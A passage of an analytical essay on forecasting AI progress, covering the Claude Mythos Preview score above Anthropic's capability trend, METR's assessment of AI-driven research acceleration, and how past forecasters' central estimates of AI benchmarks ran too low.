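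Averaging over the possible hazard rates gives a single probability of another break, but that probability depends on the prior. With one break in four years, three common uninformative priors give a 20%, 28% and 36% chance of another within a year. The count of breaks also depends on judgment, because the analyst decides how large a change of slope qualifies and when the record begins. Even so, all three probabilities are far above the zero chance assumed when extrapolating a single straight line.

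A doubling of the growth rate is easier to recognise soon after it happens than to predict. Six months after growth rises from 15 to 30 points a year, the best score should be 7.5 points above the old line, which is two and a half times the error in the example. A forecaster who updates the hazard model after each release would then start to move towards the faster trend, while one who keeps refitting a single line to the whole record would adjust much more slowly.

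## Jump or faster trend: Anthropic's models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model also scored higher than expected on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight record-setting Anthropic models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, had followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate.

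The score could have been a measurement error, a jump or the first sign of a faster trend. Each implies a very different forecast, and for several months the public had little more than that one score to judge which explanation was right.

### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced AECI and a test for acceleration. Anthropic pooled its own benchmark results with Epoch AI's public data, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It then used item response theory, a statistical method, to place the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

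The test uses only models that set a new record. Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

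Most of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose that the two lines meet at the break and that only the newest model departs from the old line. Then

slope ratio = 1 + lead/τ,

where the lead is how many months the new model is ahead of the old trend and τ is the number of months since the break. With a lead of 5.1 months, the ratio is 3.6 if the break was two months earlier, 2.1 if it was four and a half months earlier and 1.4 if it was a year earlier. Anthropic's own figures differ somewhat because the other scores also affect the two lines. The closer the break is to the last model, the higher the ratio, without limit. A ratio of 4.28 is therefore no stronger evidence of acceleration than a ratio of 1.86, since both describe the same surprise spread over different periods.

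The score was also uncertain. Anthropic estimated its error by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the interval for Mythos Preview was wide. Most benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its score depended on a few hard ones, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered it. Anthropic also refitted the scale at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first appears. This precaution is sensible because a similar procedure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* often falsely detected accelerations.

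Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. The slope-ratio test counts only models that set a record, so it excluded Opus 4.7. This makes the test lopsided, because it always includes a model far above the trend but leaves out one that returns to the trend shortly afterwards.

### A larger lead in cybersecurity

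Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested for the same jump in the narrower field of cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

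An interval that excludes zero makes pure measurement error less likely, at least for this kind of work. But the index isn't enough to establish a general jump, because Anthropic had singled out cybersecurity as the field where the model was exceptional. The lead also depended on the version tested. Some evaluators used an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger, but scores on several older benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show the difference.

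Single evaluations can exaggerate such a gain. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 rarely built a working exploit, while Mythos Preview did so far more often. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, so the test largely measured whether a model could exploit those two. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

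Data from outside the laboratory were harder to interpret. Together, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free model use for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were false alarms.

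### Three ways to read one score

A simplified version of the AECI record shows how much a forecaster's reaction depends on the statistical model. In this version, eight scores are evenly spaced over two years and lie exactly on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year. A ninth score, two months later, is 5.8 points above the line. If scores typically have an error of 1.5 points, the ninth is almost four standard deviations too high.

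Least squares, which assumes Gaussian errors and a single trend, tilts the line towards the ninth score. Estimated growth rises from 13.6 to 14.9 points a year, and the line moves up by 2 points at the date of that score. This shift covers about a third of the gap between the score and the earlier forecast, and the forecaster treats the rest as error.

A Student-t model with three degrees of freedom and the same variance hardly reacts. In fitting the line, it gives each score the weight

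w(r) = 4/(3 + r²/s²),

where r is the residual and s = 1.5/√3, or about 0.87. The ninth score ends up with about a fifteenth of the weight of a score on the line. Growth rises only to 13.7 points a year, because the model expects an occasional wild error and takes this to be one.

A regime-switching model allows for a change in the growth rate. Suppose the forecaster had given a 10% chance that growth doubled to 27.2 points a year when the eighth model came out. Doubled growth would put the ninth score 2.3 points above the old trend line. With Gaussian errors, the observed score is about 110 times as likely under doubled growth as under the old trend, which raises the probability of a doubling from 10% to 92%. With Student-t errors, the score is only about 6 times as likely under doubled growth, and the probability rises to 40%.

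| Model | Estimated growth, points a year | Forecast for a year after the ninth score, relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|
| One trend, Gaussian errors | 14.9 | +3.3 |
| One trend, Student-t errors | 13.7 | +0.3 |
| Possible doubling, Gaussian errors | 26.2 | +14.7 |
| Possible doubling, Student-t errors | 19.0 | +6.3 |

The heavy tail here is in the errors, and a forecaster who expects occasional wild measurements learns less from each one. People often recommend heavy tails as a way of taking surprises seriously, but here they have the opposite effect. If the heavy tail were in the real gains between models, the ninth score would reflect a true advance that later models would keep, and the forecast would rise by nearly the full 5.8 points.

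The 92% in the third row is also fragile, because that model doesn't allow for a jump. A forecaster might instead start with a 10% chance of a doubling, a 10% chance of a jump and an 80% chance of neither, with jump sizes following a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 points. The same score would then raise the chance of a jump to 70% and the chance of a doubling to 28%.

Adding Opus 4.7 changes the order again, to 68% for a doubling, 25% for a jump and 7% for neither. A jump shared by all later models would have put Opus 4.7 well above the old line, so its score of about +1 is strong evidence against such a jump. None of these explanations fits both scores well. In all of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 belong to one series, which is doubtful if Mythos Preview was a different size of model.

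Discounting the score was therefore defensible in April, and Opus 4.7 seemed to support this. In the example with a possible doubling and Student-t errors, including Opus 4.7 lowers the probability of a doubling from 40% to 23%. Better evidence had to come from later models, many of which Anthropic had not released.

### METR's assessment

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to list on the stock market, invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They took no payment. They dated models that Anthropic never released by when most of its employees could first use them.

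AECI has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) equates this to making roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

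The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. AECI has no natural unit, so a different assumption about difficulty can stretch or compress the top of the scale. If a one-point gain at the top of the old scale becomes a 1.5-point gain on the new one, steady growth turns into a 1.5-fold acceleration.

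Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that the scale understates Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier models should have scored higher, the earlier trend was steeper and the acceleration smaller.

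The unreleased models were the strongest public evidence against a pure jump. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off gain, later models would have improved at the old rate, staying a few points above the old trend line. Mowshowitz grants that the released models alone fit that pattern, but the unreleased models rose further and further above the line. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

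A month later Anthropic published scores for more internal models. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that one of them scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. A commenter on the post put the gain between the best internal models of September and November at 4.5 points, which is equivalent to 27 points a year, about double the old trend of 13.6. The commenter also noted that Anthropic's scores may have shifted by about two points between publications, so gains within one publication are more reliable evidence than comparisons across several.

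The data also fit a combination of a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change came ten weeks later. Much of the apparent doubling could then be a jump, followed by a smaller but lasting acceleration. dprkay also acknowledges that the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

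### A larger model or a later start

Model size is the most obvious possible cause of a one-off gain. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Moving to a larger class of model can add several points once, but repeating the gain takes another such increase in size. The difference in size would also explain why Opus 4.7, a model from the smaller class released nine days later, scored near the old trend line.

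Two pieces of evidence limit this explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Neither statement rules out a jump, because compute can grow at its usual rate overall while one model gets a large share of it and the next ones get less. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it.

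The smaller models also sped up. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the rest improved by 34.8 points a year in the recent period, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the line through Mythos. A larger class of model cannot directly explain faster growth in a smaller class, but it might do so indirectly, because developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). The small models would then be catching up, and their growth should slow as they approach the larger ones.

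Another explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from a change that had already helped OpenAI. In a post responding to METR's report, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist separates the ECI by developer. In this breakdown, the 2024 trend break, when reasoning models appeared, was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025 on both the public index and AECI. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier's growth rate did not double twice.

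On this reading, Anthropic's break came from using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, an approach that took effect there about a year later than at OpenAI. The break could then be explained without AI assistance with research, which nobody proposed as a cause of OpenAI's break because AI agents were much weaker in 2024. If one innovation caused both breaks, counting them separately would also overstate how often such innovations occur.

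A combined trend can mislead because the frontier is the highest score at any date, so it can accelerate even if no developer does. Suppose one developer's best score is 150 and grows by 15 points a year, while another's is 140 and grows by 25. After a year the second developer takes the lead, and growth at the frontier rises from 15 to 25 points a year although neither developer has sped up. Total revenue can accelerate in a similar way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew by a steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's by 10 times, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share increased.

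Late adoption of reasoning training can't easily explain another acceleration in 2026, which appeared in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to this loss (log perplexity). It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so something besides reasoning training was improving faster at OpenAI. However, the second line covers less than a year, and progress on code may not represent progress on other text.

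### How much of the speed-up came from AI

In April, Anthropic attributed the bend in its trend to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible for the main advances, who said that the AI models of the time had given little significant help. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions also proved overstated when examined, and some apparent discoveries were careful execution of an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic added that a trend measured up to Mythos Preview could not show the model's own effect on research, which would appear only in its successors.

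In a later assessment that covers some of those successors, METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Brinsa reports that METR called this share subjective and substantially uncertain, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The two accounts are compatible, because the cause of a speed-up can change while the rate stays the same.

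Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The public argument depends on how much research must speed up for capabilities to improve twice as fast. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, about 40-fold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

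Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a much lower figure. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the overall rate would then take 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9, times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the current requirement to perhaps 10 times.

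By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated the uplift from their best internal model at about 12 times. This is weak evidence, since they voted with emoji reactions. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 12 is enough to double progress. If doubling progress instead requires an uplift of 40, and progress rises as a power of labour, an uplift of 12 raises progress to only about 1.6 times the old rate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the exponent, which neither side has measured directly.

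OpenAI provides a partial comparison. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI assistance had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar effect, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's November report showed that its researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July, with a matching rise in lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a good reason not to treat AI use or lines of code as measures of progress. But a shortage of computing power could hold down the number of experiments while AI improves their quality, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that its research had not stalled.

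### Measurements that would separate the readings

Scores for models of a constant size would test whether model size explains the gain. If it does, each class of model should keep its old growth rate, with the Mythos class on a higher parallel line. If distillation explains the recent speed-up of the smaller models, their growth should fall below 34.8 points a year as they near the Mythos line. Anthropic could also publish each model's training compute, which would show whether Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and whether Opus 4.7 was below it.

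Pretraining losses could help show what caused the speed-up. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve going back to the first Claude model. A bend in that curve in late 2025 would suggest better pretraining, while a smooth curve alongside a bend in AECI would suggest reinforcement learning. A commenter on Lifland's post reads the chart as showing that Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, shared the same pretraining, which would mean that any gain between them came from later stages. To test nostalgebraist's explanation, analysts would also need to know when each company expanded its reinforcement learning.

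Measuring the models again would show how much of the original 5.8 points was error. Anthropic could rescore the April version of Mythos Preview, along with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on harder benchmarks introduced since April. Using the same benchmarks for every developer would also help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies.

Resolving the remaining disagreement, over whether AI is driving the faster trend, requires time more than access. A one-off improvement in training methods should leave growth at a new constant rate. If AI speeds up research and each new model speeds it up further, the growth rate should keep rising unless ideas become harder to find at the same pace. Starting from 27 points a year, constant growth adds 13.5 points in six months, while a rate that doubles over a year adds about 16. The 2.6-point difference is close to the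 error in a single comparison of two models. After a full year, the totals are 27 and 39, and that gap is too large to attribute to error in a few scores.

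## The forecasting record: how far and why forecasters missed

Claude Mythos Preview surprised anyone who had extrapolated Anthropic's old trend, but one surprise is weak evidence that a forecast was bad. A sound forecast gives extreme outcomes some probability, so a few of them should happen. If outcomes keep falling on the same side of the central estimate, that estimate was probably wrong, and a heavier tail would have been the wrong fix. Forecasters have made enough dated predictions since 2021 to test this, at least roughly.

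### Placing outcomes at their percentiles

An outcome's percentile is the share of probability that the forecaster placed below it. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a score will be under 60 and the score is exactly 60, the outcome is at the 90th percentile. Over many sound forecasts, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows where outcomes fall, on average, when Gaussian forecasts with 90% intervals have different faults.

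| Fault in the forecasts | Below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Standard deviation half what it should be | 20.5% | 59% | 20.5% |
| Centre 1.4 standard deviations too low | 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| Right variance, but outcomes follow a Student-t with three degrees of freedom | 3.3% | 93.5% | 3.3% |

Intervals that are too narrow and intervals centred too low produce about the same number of misses here, so only the side on which the misses fall distinguishes the two errors. Five misses that all fall above the interval are about 32 times as likely when the intervals are centred too low as when they are too narrow.

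The last row matters most for the argument about tails. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a thin tail but has the variance right misses a 90% interval slightly less often than expected, but the misses are much larger. Frequent misses therefore point to an error in the forecast's centre or width, whatever the shape of the tail.

All this assumes independent outcomes. AI benchmarks are far from independent, because the same few models set the records on most of them.

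### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The first results came a year later.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
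| MMLU (academic exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside, above the forecast |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside, below the forecast |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. On the log-odds scale, forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7, but the actual gain was 2.6. A single model, Minerva, accounted for the whole gain, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts were due. Had they published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Because the miss depends on a single jump, it can't show by itself that the centre of the forecast distribution was wrong.

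*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports how the following year's forecasts, made in the summer of 2022, turned out. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a later deadline, yet the MMLU result again landed far above their distribution. One participant recalled that Hypermind had earlier capped how wide a forecast could be, so the software may have caused part of the miss. In any case, some forecasters corrected the centre of their forecasts within a year, while others with access to the same information did not.

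### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, a tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from 169 people, some experts in the relevant fields and some superforecasters, who have strong records on other kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

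| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose each figure is the chance of a result at least this good. For four independent, well-calibrated forecasts, the probability that the four chances add up to s or less is s⁴/24, for s up to 1. The superforecasters' chances add up to 0.389, and a total that low or lower should occur about once in 1,000 sets of four forecasts. The experts' chances add up to 0.985, and a total that low or lower should occur about once in 25 sets.

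But progress in language models drove all four outcomes. If they were perfectly correlated, they count as one outcome, at about the 90th percentile for superforecasters and the 75th for experts, and neither is remarkable. The record is more surprising than one such outcome but less surprising than four independent ones. More language benchmarks from the same years would hardly clarify how surprising it is, but results from later years would.

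Separate evidence suggests that some superforecasters started from stale information. According to Steinhardt, their first-round forecast for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, because they had missed Minerva's score of 50%. They raised the forecast later in the tournament.

The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Crowds of forecasters aren't usually far off, either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

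Across the tournament's settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such an algorithm.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a later survey in which 421 people predicted five benchmark scores a year ahead. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and for RE-Bench. It was too low for Cybench (62% against 82%) and OSWorld (60% against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-Bench Verified (88% against 80.9%).

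This looks much more like ordinary error around a reasonable central estimate. Outside the benchmarks, the same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Many individuals still gave intervals that were too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% intervals on how AI would rank in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow, and so far apart, that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be.

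*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A distribution that pools all the forecasts should then have a standard deviation about √2, or 1.4, times that of a typical expert's forecast, so anyone who adopts one expert's interval is likely to be overconfident.

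### The time-horizon forecast of January 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts appear on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey and badly underestimated revenue. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra had set the median above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, in case the faster recent trend was real.

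Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That was still within the forecast, but the forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

If the original forecast is Gaussian in the logarithm of hours above its median, that guess of 100 hours falls at the forecast's 99th percentile. The 80th percentile of a Gaussian is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is ln(40/24)/0.84, or about 0.61, which puts 100 hours 2.3 standard deviations above the median.

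The measurement is too poor to show whether a forecaster's distribution was sound. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how they treat cheating. By a similar calculation, the 11-hour estimate falls at the 8th percentile of Cotra's forecast, the 71-hour estimate at the 96th, and the estimate of more than 270 hours above the 99.9th.

In January, Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If these probabilities were sound, AI should manage five of the ten on average. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports progress as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 and probably produced a passable visual novel. It had also proved publishable theorems, though perhaps it could not write the paper unaided, and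 no one had seen it organise a wedding.

That makes four out of ten, where a steady pace towards five would have given three, though one extra task is weak evidence on its own. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on schedule.

### Todd's scoring and the reasons for the low centre

The broadest recent review is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

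Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are inside their intervals so far, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. A forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. If the intervals were merely too narrow, two misses would still fall on the same side half the time, so the case that forecasts were centred too low depends on how many other people missed in the same direction. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated the outcomes most, and AI experts were closer. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

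Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. If the annual chance were constant over those fifteen years, the chance in the first year would be about 6%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

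Todd blames two mistakes for central forecasts that were too low. First, Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster trend of 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Second, Todd had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, although in log-odds it is about as large as one from 10% to 20% (0.7 and 0.8).

FrontierMath shows how much the scale matters. The best score was 2% in early December 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model later that month, and 40.7% a year later. Repeating that year's gain in log-odds would have given a forecast for the end of 2026 of 60% if the gain was measured from o3's score, or 96% if it was measured from the score just before o3. Both forecasts are much closer to 94% than 32% is, and neither requires assuming a heavy tail. Todd could not have known the year-end score in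 August, but reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterwards.

Part of the gap may also come from flaws in the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and fixing them raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

A central forecast can stay wrong for years if it assumes a return to normal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples from outside AI. Official projections of solar power repeatedly showed installation levelling off, and UN projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. Each new projection missed in the same direction as the last. Growth does level off eventually, but a forecaster who predicts every year that it is about to will be wrong until it does.

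Revisions can reveal that a forecast's central estimate is off before any outcome is known. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year ought to move it now, so a sound forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over five years. In one survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. These methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few settled forecasts for proper calibration.

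### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also long made the opposite error, predicting faster AI progress than occurred. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that they would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many such cases. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among its five settled predictions. All four predicted progress that was too fast, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

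Neither collection measures bias. The archive contains only failures, and the ledger contains the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Accounts of how AI beat expectations have the same weakness, because people write them after being surprised. If 50 sound forecasters each make 20 predictions, about 50 outcomes will land above their 95th percentile estimates by chance, which is enough examples for a long article. A conclusion about bias requires a list of predictions fixed in advance, with the ordinary results included.

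Over longer periods, the misses on such lists look smaller. In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that, six years later, their forecasts were "just right" overall. By then AI could write school essays but had not mastered laundry folding or Angry Birds. Cotra and Kelsey Piper, on Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can hold if the central forecasts were too low only for language models and the skills built on them.

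Judging a forecast before its end date introduces a subtler bias. If a score passes its year-end forecast in April, the forecast is already known to be too low, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Cotra's August review and Todd's October review both have this bias, and some of their open forecasts may still prove too high. The bias doesn't affect the Hypermind results or the 2025 survey, which had fixed dates.

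Together with those fixed-date results, the evidence suggests that forecasters' central estimates were too low for language models and mathematics, and that narrow intervals made the errors worse. It gives much less support to the idea that the central estimates were right and the outcomes were a run of rare draws.

### Jumps in past technologies

A forecaster who distrusts trend lines might instead fit a distribution to the sizes of past jumps. The largest collection of jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It measures how many years ahead of the previous trend each new data point came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, it would be at 610 today on trend. A new invention that takes it to 800 puts it 190 units above the trend, which is a jump of 95 years.

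AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress and called those of at least 100 years large. It found 88 jumps in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Many of the trends were already irregular, and only 20 of the jumps clearly departed from what came before. Fourteen of those 20 were large, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. Because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, that rate is a loose upper bound for technology in general.

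Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a jump of 10 years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, fell short of that, as did every chess program from 1984 to 2018. The largest chess jump shown in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is a little over five years. AI Impacts found no convincing argument there for expecting large jumps in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies.

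These counts give a crude estimate of the tail. If 39 of the 88 jumps larger than 10 years are also larger than 100 years, a Pareto tail has exponent α = log₁₀(88/39), or about 0.35, and a tail index ξ = 1/α of about 2.8. Using only the clear departures gives a ξ of about 6.5. Both values of ξ are far above 1, so the expected size of a jump would be infinite.

These values depend heavily on the unit. Dividing by the old growth rate can turn even a small advance in a stagnant field into centuries of progress. Nuclear weapons count as a jump of about 7,000 years partly because explosives had improved so slowly. The values also depend on the curve fitted to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

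A century of progress is too large a unit for measuring jumps in AI. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it equals 1,500 points, while only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Mythos Preview's lead of about five months would not register.

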